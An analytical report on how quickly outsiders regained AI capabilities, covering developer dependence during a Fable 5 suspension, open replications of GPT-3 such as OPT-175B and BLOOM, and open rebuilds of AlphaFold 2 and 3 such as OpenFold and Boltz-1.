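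Few businesses made Fable 5 their main model, however. A month after its return, it made up 6% of the tokens that companies bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on them, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026). Vercel's figures imply a higher share, about a fifth of gateway spending on Anthropic in July, but Vercel has different customers and values every request at list price. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) gives another Ramp breakdown, with Fable 5 at 8.0% of spending in July and Opus 4.8 at 28.0%. The Claude models in that breakdown add up to only 63%, so the percentages are probably shares of spending on all companies' models. If so, Fable 5 accounted for about 13% of spending on Anthropic, close to the 11.4% in Ramp's other report.

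### Price and newer rivals

Ramp attributes the modest uptake to price. Fable 5 cost businesses roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in July they spent about 75% as much on it as on Sol. After its return, Fable 5 also faced competition from Sol, which had not been available when developers first tried the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI previewed Sol to a small group on 26 June, again at the government's request. It launched Sol widely in July.

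On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5's share of gateway spending then fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while Opus 5 reached 22.5%, according to Vercel figures reported in TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. The suspension is unlikely to have caused this shift, since it had ended a month earlier.

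The next Fable model offers a rough comparison. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in early September without interruption, and TechCentral.ie reported that it accounted for only 3.7% of gateway spending over its first 12 days. Demand for an expensive model can evidently be weak without a suspension. Price alone doesn't explain the low share either, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at the same price, accounted for 7.7%.

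Developers don't always make the choice themselves. Ramp learned from businesses that some companies now set defaults that steer staff away from the most expensive models (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). Distrust may have kept other developers away. *Quantitative Analysis* describes growing irritation with Anthropic on developer forums, where some called the terms of return a bait and switch. Forum comments are a poor guide to what people buy, though, and the post misstates some of the terms they were angry about. It describes Opus 4.8 as taking over coding and debugging generally, but Anthropic described this only for blocked requests.

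### Which work can move to another model

How much a suspension harms a developer also depends on how much of their accumulated work is tied to the missing system. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) analyses this for platforms that host other companies' AI agents. Developers there build workflows, connections to tools, tests and records of completed tasks. They can copy much of this, but its value partly depends on things the platform holds, such as credentials, reputation and the history it uses to decide which agent gets a task.

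The paper is a theoretical model, with no data on developers. In it, a developer's investment *e* depends on what that investment would be worth elsewhere:

e = (r₀ + μpq) / c

Here r₀ is the return on what the developer can always take along, such as general skills and code. The platform lets the developer export a share *p* of the rest, and the new platform recognises a share *q* of that. μ is the value of recognised work, and *c* reflects the cost of investing. With Xie's illustrative values (r₀ = 0.8, μ = 2, c = 4) and a new platform that recognises everything (*q* = 1), investment is 0.2 when nothing else can move (*p* = 0) and 0.7 when everything can (*p* = 1). Because *p* and *q* multiply, an export adds nothing to the developer's return if no other platform recognises it.

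Xie mainly discusses platforms that raise fees once developers have committed, but the same distinctions help when a model becomes unavailable. The table applies them to a change of model. Xie doesn't discuss prompts separately, so the row on prompts extends the original distinctions.

| Accumulated work | What can move | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Wording that suited the old model's habits |
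| Tests | The test cases and scoring rules | The test runs, because old results describe the old model |
| Tool connections | Connectors built to a shared standard | Logins and permissions tied to the old platform |
| Task records and stored memory | Copies, if users and the platform allow it | Checks that past success predicts success with the new model |
| Reputation and routing history | Little, unless the new platform recognises it | A track record on the new platform |

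Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let different models use the same tools, but they don't prove that a new model is as reliable as the old one. Xie therefore proposes attaching the task, model version, test procedure and date to each record, so that others can judge whether it still applies. Old results may also no longer apply when access to the original model returns. Tests that a team ran on Fable 5 on 11 June gave little indication of how it would handle debugging requests in July, because the new classifier now screened those requests.

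Many teams change models often. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Vercel reports that among the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Developers who choose a gateway probably want to be able to switch, so others may find switching harder. A team that fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 kept the same logins and billing.

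### Windsurf's longer dependence on Claude

Windsurf, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had more at stake when it lost most of its direct access to Claude a year earlier. On 3 June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That deal collapsed in July. On 14 July Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying Windsurf and that the tool would have full access to the latest Claude models.

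Windsurf's gap in Claude access lasted about six weeks, roughly twice as long as the Fable 5 suspension, but was less complete. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other providers, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. The greater danger was to its business, because rival tools still offered Claude and customers who switched to them had no particular reason to return in July. We cannot tell how many returned without usage figures from before and after.

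Windsurf's staff had also changed by then. Days before the sale to Cognition, Google had hired Mohan and some of Windsurf's researchers and engineers. Cognition could restore access to Claude through an agreement with Anthropic, but this couldn't bring back those employees or whatever they knew about making the tool work well with the models.

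## Open replications of GPT-3

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 but did not release the model. Outsiders who wanted to train a similar model, rather than just send requests to GPT-3, had to rebuild nearly every component from the paper. Meta's OPT-175B, the first public attempt to copy GPT-3 at full size, came out about 23 months after the paper, though it is less clear whether it was as good.

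### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. For each model, it gives the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). It also lists the sources of the training text. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a smaller web collection, two sets of books and Wikipedia.

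The GPT-3 paper outlines how OpenAI cleaned its web data. OpenAI filtered the pages by their similarity to high-quality reference text, then removed near-duplicate documents, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Outside developers could not have assembled exactly the same data, because OpenAI did not release the filtered text and described the two book collections only as "internet-based books corpora". It also did not release the training code or the weights.

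On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a commercial API to a limited group of customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the models: it needed the revenue, few organisations could afford to run models this large, and it could cut off abusive customers but could not take back a released model. In September, OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Developers with API access therefore had use capability from the first summer, but build capability took much longer.

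### Four replications in two years

| Model | Makers | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, with EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted limits on use |

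EleutherAI, a largely volunteer research collective, first built the Pile, a public collection of more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, film subtitles and web pages. Both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were trained on it.

The group could not afford to try out different settings on a 20-billion-parameter model. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explain that they took most of them from OpenAI's paper and chose a learning rate between those of the two nearest GPT-3 models. They trained on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. A common estimate of training computing is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives:

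GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

GPT-NeoX-20B: 6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

EleutherAI's model took about 18% as much computing to train as GPT-3. It was the largest model of its type that anyone could download at the time, but it wasn't a full replication.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta set out in *OPT* to match GPT-3's sizes and performance, and trained their largest model on 992 A100 chips. They released the models with up to 66 billion parameters openly, but limited the 175-billion-parameter model to non-commercial research. BigScience, an international collaboration led by Hugging Face, built BLOOM with more than $3 million of computing from French public research agencies. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips. BLOOM covered many languages, so it was a less direct copy of GPT-3.

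### Time, money and staff

Hugging Face's *OPT* dates Meta's first release to 3 May 2022. Counted from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI posted its paper, the recovery lag is just over 23 months. Meta spent only a small part of that time on the work. One analyst estimated in 2022 what each project needed, with 90% confidence ranges for the costs:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
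| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which could be up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent. Meta could also use better public software for splitting a model across many chips.

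The $1.7 million figure probably understates what Meta had to pay. Its engineers noted that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, $1.7 million covers 28 days, but the final run took 63 days from start to finish, which would cost about $3.8 million. The estimate of $6 million for the whole project is more plausible.

Meta finished training on 6 January 2022, about 19 months after OpenAI's paper, and published four months later. Most of those 19 months passed before the project began. DeepMind, which already had a language-model team and plenty of chips, had trained Gopher within about seven months of the paper. Gopher was probably the first model to outperform GPT-3, and DeepMind kept it closed. A well-equipped laboratory could evidently work from OpenAI's description fairly quickly, so Meta's 23-month delay reflects who had the computing and wanted to release the result more than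 how long the rebuilding took.

The same analyst tried to estimate the effect of each missing component separately. Published training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI about two months (range one to six months) but Meta only about two weeks (range one to six weeks). The lack of data and of code to process it delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks, while OpenAI's published settings saved it about two weeks. These are informed guesses, and EleutherAI's figures are longer partly because its contributors mostly worked part-time. Still, the difference between the two teams fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, because Meta already had engineers who could write most of the missing code.

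### Did the same size give the same capability?

Zhang and colleagues describe OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. They tested it on 16 standard language tasks and compared the results mainly with the scores in OpenAI's paper. In zero-shot tests, where the model gets an instruction but no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both families of models gave erratic results, probably because the test sets were small, one with only 56 questions.

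OPT looks weaker when the prompt includes examples. In the text of its paper, Meta describes OPT's average one-shot and few-shot results as similar to GPT-3's, but it acknowledges in the chart caption that OPT lags behind. The gap matters because learning from a few examples in the prompt was the main achievement OpenAI reported for GPT-3.

Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, applied a stricter standard, counting a replication as a failure if a model of similar or larger size did not match the results in the original paper. He judged that both OPT-175B and BLOOM failed. He doubted that OPT's results would hold over the wider range of tasks on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3. The 16 tasks Meta used to test OPT leave out a lot, including translation and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 71.2% with examples in the prompt.

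Yang's own benchmark evidence is thin, though. He gives no task-by-task scores for OPT or BLOOM. He cites HELM, Stanford's broad comparison of language models, and users who found OpenAI's API much better than the open models. By 2023, however, the API offered models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Yang acknowledges this but says the instruction-trained versions of OPT and BLOOM were still much worse than OpenAI's. OpenAI's extra training was also different, so this comparison can't show that the original GPT-3 was better than the original OPT.

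Differences in testing account for some of the gap. On MultiRC, a reading test where OPT did badly, Meta could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even with OpenAI's own model. On a test of detecting hate speech, OPT did far better than GPT-3 did through the API, scoring 0.759 against 0.354 in one version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety controls in the API may have lowered GPT-3's score, or that OPT benefited from the unmoderated social media text in its training data. The same text may also explain why OPT produced toxic language more often.

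OPT was comparable to GPT-3 in zero-shot performance on the tasks Meta chose. Calling it comparable overall is too generous, because it trailed in few-shot tests and Meta did not test most of what GPT-3 could do. The evidence that BLOOM was comparable to GPT-3 is even weaker. Much of BLOOM's training was on languages other than English, so English benchmarks alone would underrate it.

### Yang's explanations

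#### Filtering

Yang lists data as the first factor. OpenAI used a classifier, a small program trained to tell good text from bad, to choose web pages for GPT-3. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) calculates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of the data. According to Yang, the makers of OPT and BLOOM did not use such a classifier.

Meta's training data for OPT included the Pile's web pages, which EleutherAI had already filtered with its own classifier. Meta therefore inherited some filtering, though it was perhaps less strict than OpenAI's.

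There is better evidence for the general claim that filtering helps. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes a large open data set, reports training small models on differently cleaned versions of the same web text. The version that produced the highest overall benchmark score had near-duplicates removed and was filtered with rules DeepMind had published for Gopher. But an unfiltered version did best on one measure, how well a model predicts text from many different sources. Filtering can apparently improve test scores while narrowing the range of text a model handles well.

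OpenAI's classifier was not especially hard to rebuild from the GPT-3 paper alone, either. *Data-Juicer* (2023), which presents a set of data-processing tools, followed the paper's description and produced a classifier that kept roughly the same share of Common Crawl as the original, though not necessarily the same pages. It scored 97.5% on the developers' own test data, but a version for computer code scored only 61.6%.

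#### Deduplication and variety

Repeated documents can lead a model to memorise text instead of learning general patterns. Yang argues that many duplicates remained in OPT's data after cleaning, citing Meta's paper. But the paper reports that the Pile was full of duplicates before cleaning, and it advises others to clean it too.

Some near-duplicates probably remained. Meta removed documents only if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.95. This measure is the number of distinct text fragments two documents share, divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two combined. Two documents that shared 90 of 100 fragments would both have stayed in.

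Duplicates in the training data probably did little harm. Black and colleagues left them in the Pile and trained for more than one full pass through it, and the model's error on held-out text kept falling. They had no deduplicated model of the same size for comparison, so the duplicates could still have made the model somewhat worse. OpenAI also repeated the sources it favoured, training GPT-3 on all of Wikipedia about 3.4 times. Yang also mentions newer research that found deduplication less important than he had assumed.

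He also suggests that BLOOM's data contained too much academic text and too little general web text. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it.

#### Unstable training

During training, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) should fall steadily. In very large models it sometimes rises sharply, and the run may never recover. Meta had this problem repeatedly with OPT, so Yang's claim about the instability itself is well supported.

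Yang attributes part of the replications' weaker performance to number formats. Storing numbers in 16 bits saves memory, but Meta used float16, which covers a much narrower range than bfloat16, so large values can overflow and tiny ones can round to zero. According to Teague's (2022) unofficial workshop notes, *Has It Trained Yet?*, Meta's Susan Zhang described not using bfloat16 as an oversight. BigScience switched to bfloat16 for BLOOM but kept an extra layer it had added to stabilise earlier float16 experiments. Yang cites research that found this layer made zero-shot performance worse.

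Meta also departed from OpenAI's published settings. For the 175-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00006, while Zhang and colleagues list a maximum of 0.00012, twice as high. Lowering the rate fixed problems in OPT's training more often than any other change did. The higher setting may have contributed to those problems, but nobody repeated the run with OpenAI's value to find out.

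OPT-175B's training was unstable, but no one trained a second copy without the interruptions for comparison. It is therefore unknown how much worse the instability made the finished model.

#### Amount of training

Yang's last explanation is the weakest for GPT-3, as his own figures show:

| Model | Tokens in the training data | Tokens seen during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion |
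| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion |

OPT was trained on as much text as GPT-3, and BLOOM was trained on more. Too little training could help explain why they performed worse than PaLM, a larger Google model trained on 770 billion tokens, but not why they performed worse than GPT-3.

OPT was trained on less varied text than GPT-3, because Meta went through its smaller collection about 1.7 times. The difference is smaller than it appears in the first column, because OpenAI used less than half of its Common Crawl text and less than half of one book collection. GPT-3 was trained on about 238 billion different tokens, based on the proportions in its paper, and OPT on at most 180 billion. BLOOM was probably trained on more than either.

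Filtering has the best experimental support of these explanations, and instability is the best documented. Neither has been tested on a model of this size, and doing so would require another training run costing millions.

### What the OPT logbook records

Unlike OpenAI, Meta released the daily notes of the engineers who kept its training run going. The logbook is 114 pages long, and much of it is the kind of know-how that papers leave out.

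According to Teague's notes, the project began with five engineers, who had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that the model needed 33 days of continuous training, which seemed to leave two months for preparation. In the first month they went through about ten false starts, changing settings and often changing them back. A bug in the code that split the model's calculations between chips made some of those experiments useless, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. The team then started run 11, which it hoped would be the real one, but abandoned it for run 12.

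The final run began on 5 November 2021. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or about one restart every 14 hours. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machine, removed it and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months. *OPT-175B*, a technical reference page, estimates that the system was training only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the estimate assumes the chips always worked at their top recorded speed.

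When the loss shot up, the team usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They learned to choose the checkpoint by watching the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero in float16. Restarting after the scale had collapsed was likely to fail again, so they looked for a checkpoint where it was still at least 1 and the signals in the model's last layer would soon start to shrink.

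Other changes were closer to guesswork. Early in training, the engineers lowered the limit on the size of each adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Partway through the run, they moved to a newer version of the underlying software, which made training faster and more stable. The team mostly settled such questions by arguing them out because they had no time for proper experiments. The abstract for a later talk by Zhang, announced in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), also describes the experimentation as "rather haphazard" because of the lack of time.

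A reader could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's paper, and Zhang reported that many of the problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scales. Papers also contain mistakes that readers will catch only if they have experience or can check the code. Black and colleagues print a learning rate of 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-NeoX-20B and explain that it lies between two of OpenAI's values, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. The printed rate is below both, so they almost certainly meant 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. Anyone who copied the printed number would adjust the model's weights in steps a tenth of the intended size.

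Logbooks let later teams avoid some of these mistakes. BigScience published its logbook for BLOOM, and *Resources* (2024) collects links to several more. Software also now does much of the work that was once manual. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, but automated systems handled about 99% of them.

Pretraining a large language model still takes practical know-how. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a training session for people who already use supercomputers, covers data preparation, hardware failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts as lessons from the laboratory's own runs.

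### Rebuilding the data in public

The Pile gave outsiders a usable data set within about eight months of GPT-3's paper, but it was smaller than OpenAI's and full of duplicates. Better replacements did not appear until 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi produced RefinedWeb for its Falcon models. Its researchers used only web pages, filtered and deduplicated them heavily, and found that models trained on the result could outperform those trained on hand-picked collections like the Pile. This suggested that outsiders did not need OpenAI's unidentified books. However, the institute released only about 600 billion of RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens.

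Ai2 went further with Dolma, also in 2023, releasing about 3 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, books and encyclopedias, together with the tools used to process them. Other developers could inspect the data, change a filter and run the process again. RedPajama did this kind of work on an even larger scale, and its best version of the web data beat RefinedWeb on several benchmarks.

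By then the public collections were several times larger than what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They were substitutes for OpenAI's original text, which nobody outside the company has to compare them with. This is a significant problem for researchers who want to know why GPT-3 behaved as it did, though it hardly matters to developers who want a model of similar quality. Black and colleagues called the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in comparing their model with GPT-3.

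### Fully open models in 2025 and 2026

Developers did not need to copy GPT-3's size to match its performance. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. By DeepMind's formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens could match GPT-3's expected loss with a third of the computing used for GPT-3. The analyst who estimated OPT's cost calculated that this training run would cost about $1 million on rented chips, excluding experiments and failed attempts. A team starting then would have needed less money than Meta but several times as much text as was used to train GPT-3, so the public data sets mattered.

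Developers can now get all the main components of some capable models. Examples include Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in September 2025 with up to 70 billion.

With releases like these, a newcomer no longer has to guess at the data mix or rewrite the training code, which took EleutherAI months. Developers who have only a model's weights and want to retrain it from scratch still face much the same problem EleutherAI did in 2020.

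Companies now seldom disclose as much about their leading closed models as OpenAI did about GPT-3, so outsiders trying to copy these models often have even less to work from.

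## Open replications of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 2, its model for predicting protein structures, and the code to run it, so biologists could use it straight away. DeepMind withheld the training code and much of the training data, and outsiders took about a year to train an equally good model. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it at first released only a paper and a website. Several groups built similar models within months, but open models took about two years to match AlphaFold 3 on its hardest task.

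### What the AlphaFold systems predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. Both systems learned from structures that biologists had determined by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They also use alignments, which line up a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind also used trained models to predict structures that nobody had solved and added these predictions to the training data, which is called self-distillation.

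### What the weights of AlphaFold 2 allowed

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and published the paper and code in July 2021. With the model's weights, researchers could make faster prediction tools, rank candidate structures and build the model into programs for new purposes, such as predicting how proteins bind to short chains of amino acids.

The release of AlphaFold 2 let outsiders use the model at once, but they could not easily train a variant for a new task. DeepMind could, and it retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins that bind together to produce AlphaFold-Multimer, then the best predictor of such complexes. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) points out that for some time only DeepMind had this ability. Outsiders therefore still had to recover most of the capability to build such models.

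Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist now at Columbia University, co-founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to rebuild the system openly. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, drug companies helped pay for the computing because they did not want to depend on Google. In return, they got early access to the project's models and a say in its priorities.

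### What OpenFold rebuilt

The OpenFold team first reproduced the model code so exactly that DeepMind's weights work in OpenFold and OpenFold's weights work in AlphaFold 2. This makes errors easier to find, because if DeepMind's weights give the right predictions in OpenFold, the model code is probably correct and any remaining fault is in the training code or the data.

The team next wrote the training code from the description in DeepMind's paper, then gathered the data. About 132,000 distinct experimental structures were available from the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind had not released its alignments, so the team used OpenProteinSet, the team's public reconstruction of them, which uses newer sequence databases where available.

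To produce OpenFold's self-distillation data, Ahdritz and colleagues filtered about 15 million alignments down to 270,262, whereas DeepMind had reported 355,993 from the same database. They suspect that they interpreted an ambiguous filtering step differently. They then used AlphaFold 2 itself to predict the structures. A team without the weights would first have had to train a preliminary model to produce this data, so OpenFold was not rebuilt from a paper alone.

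Some training runs also stalled. The team measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby parts of a predicted structure match those in the real one. Most runs reached about 0.83 within a few thousand steps, but some stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 and improved only after more than 10,000 steps. Other developers who trained OpenFold had the same problem.

The likely cause was how DeepMind's training procedure capped the measured error. AlphaFold 2 trained on proteins in batches and capped the error for every protein in about 90% of batches. Early in training, most errors are above the cap, so the model learns very little from a capped batch. OpenFold instead capped about 90% of the proteins within each batch, which left some uncapped examples in every batch. All 15 test runs with this change improved quickly, compared with two of five under the old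 procedure. The OpenFold team could not tell whether the problem came from AlphaFold 2's design or from a mistake in their own code.

### Seven weeks of computing, about a year of work

OpenFold's training took about 50,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour is a GPU-hour) on 44 Nvidia A100 chips:

50,000 / 44 ≈ 1,136 hours, or about 47 days

The recovery lag was much longer, at about a year from DeepMind's release of the code. OpenFold was still training during much of CASP15, the 2022 round of a long-running structure prediction contest, so it can't have been finished much before the middle of that year. Most of the lag must have gone into writing code, preparing data and finding money and chips. The journal paper came out only in May 2024, but other groups had already built on OpenFold by then, so the publication date is a poor measure of recovery.

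The finished OpenFold model closely matched AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 structures from CAMEO, a service that tests predictors on newly solved proteins. A later run with the revised capping procedure scored 0.902 on those structures, almost the same as the first run. OpenFold made predictions three to four times as fast as AlphaFold 2. On a single chip, it could handle proteins more than 4,000 amino acids long, whereas AlphaFold 2 ran out of memory beyond 2,500.

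OpenFold's final training run was cheap by the standards of large language models. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) lists an A100 on Google's cloud at about $5 an hour, which would put the run at roughly $250,000. Meta used 992 A100s to train OPT-175B. The whole OpenFold project needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Understanding AI.

### Retraining on less data

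Once the OpenFold team could train the model from scratch, they could study questions that they could not have answered with the finished weights alone. The model reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the full training time, so the team could repeat the early part of training many times with different data.

| Training data | lDDT on CAMEO proteins |
|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.83 |
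| 10,000 protein chains chosen at random | above 0.81 |
| 1,000 chains chosen at random | 0.64 |
| Chains from 10% of known fold types (about 6,400) | 0.68 |
| Chains from 5% of known fold types (about 2,000) | 0.57 |
| Proteins made mainly of helices (15,400 chains) | 0.69 |
| Proteins made mainly of sheets (21,100 chains) | 0.71 |

Helices and sheets are the two most common local shapes in proteins. A model trained mainly on one of them could still predict the structures of many proteins that contain both, though it predicted the shape that was rarer in its training data poorly. Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity, since training on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types produced a worse model than training on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

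Ahdritz and colleagues stress that even the model trained on 1,000 chains did better than the first AlphaFold, which had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 round of CASP. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, so the comparison is rough. The short runs also failed to learn rarer local shapes. Every model received alignments, which contain much structural information. The results therefore don't show that 1,000 examples would be enough for a problem without alignments.

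Still, the experiments suggest that a team with only part of DeepMind's data could have built a useful model. The Protein Data Bank had only 1,664 RNA structures, for example, and shortages like this had made researchers doubt whether AlphaFold's approach would work for other molecules.

Other developers soon used OpenFold in their own systems. ESMFold replaced the alignments with a language model trained on protein sequences, and FastFold sped up training by spreading it across more chips.

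### AlphaFold 3 without code

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code or weights, though scientists could use it for non-commercial work through a website. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. One biologist complained that nobody could test or reproduce the paper's claims. DeepMind had a commercial reason to withhold the code and weights, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. DeepMind soon promised to release a version within six months, as Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* recounts.

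Outsiders did not wait. By late September, Towards AI's *First Winners Emerge in the “Race” to Open-Source AlphaFold 3* (2024) was already reporting the first open versions. Four replications came out within about eight months of the paper:

| Model | Makers | Released | What they released | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu's PaddleHelix team | August 2024 | Weights and code for running the model | Academic research |
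| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Weights and code for running the model | Limits on commercial use at first, later any use |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | Weights, code for running and training, data and benchmarks | MIT licence, any use |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | Weights, code for running and training, and the steps for preparing the data | Apache 2.0, any use |

The license terms mattered as much as the release dates. A university laboratory could use HelixFold3 in August, but a drug company could not rely on it. Boltz-1 was the first of the four models that companies could both use commercially and retrain. They waited about six months for it, compared with the 23 months between GPT-3's paper and OPT-175B.

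### Four months at MIT

A small MIT group led by graduate students Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso and researcher Saro Passaro developed Boltz-1 in four months, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. They released it in November, so they probably began around July, about two months after DeepMind's paper.

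They started from a good position. Besides the public structures, they had OpenFold's roughly 270,000 predicted structures and the alignments that went with them, so they did not have to make their own. They also trained for less time than DeepMind. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, in *Boltz-1*, report the number of training steps and the batch size, which together give the number of training examples:

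AlphaFold 3: about 150,000 × 256 ≈ 38 million

Boltz-1: 68,000 × 128 ≈ 8.7 million

They estimate that AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing. They attribute part of the saving to their own improvements, such as a better way of choosing which part of a large structure to train on. They lacked the resources to test these changes separately at full size, so it is hard to say how much each one helped.

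The work still required far more computing power than a university group normally has. In Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, Corso called the scale the biggest challenge. The group obtained chips from the US Department of Energy and later from Genesis Therapeutics, a drug company.

DeepMind's paper was detailed, but it seems to have contained mistakes. AlphaFold 3 starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, a method known as diffusion. In training, a formula determines how heavily an error counts at each level of randomness, *t*, with *σ* standing for the typical spread of the data:

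AlphaFold 3's paper: (*t*² + *σ*²) / (*t* + *σ*)²

Boltz-1: (*t*² + *σ*²) / (*t* × *σ*)²

The only difference is a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign. But if *σ* is 1 and *t* is 0.1, when the structure is almost finished, the first formula gives a weight of about 0.83 and the second a weight of 101. Wohlwend and colleagues took their version from earlier work on diffusion, whereas a newcomer to diffusion models might well have copied the printed formula. The group also says that some of its departures from AlphaFold 3 may simply correct misprints. The developers of Protenix corrected typographical errors too and had to interpret ambiguous passages, according to the European Bioinformatics Institute's guide *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*

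Using the public data also took practical knowledge. Wohlwend told MIT CSAIL about spending long nights on the Protein Data Bank and said of the knowledge this required, "There are no shortcuts." Biologists built the archive for other biologists, and it has many special cases. Some entries list several small molecules in the same place, perhaps as alternatives. Boltz-1 sometimes predicted whole molecules lying on top of one another, and the team suspected that such entries were one cause. Another possible cause was training on smaller pieces of each structure to save computing.

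### Who got access in November 2024, and who didn't

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, about six months after the paper, according to an update to the original announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). Anyone could download the code for non-commercial work, but scientists had to request the weights through a form. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, gave the approval time as two to three days. Approval could evidently take longer, since Wohlwend and colleagues were still waiting for the weights they had requested when they wrote their first paper on Boltz-1 that month.

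Boltz-1 came out about a week after DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code, so that release can't have contributed much to it. Its developers had worked from the AlphaFold 3 paper, and they compared Boltz-1 only with Chai-1 because they had no copy of AlphaFold 3 to test.

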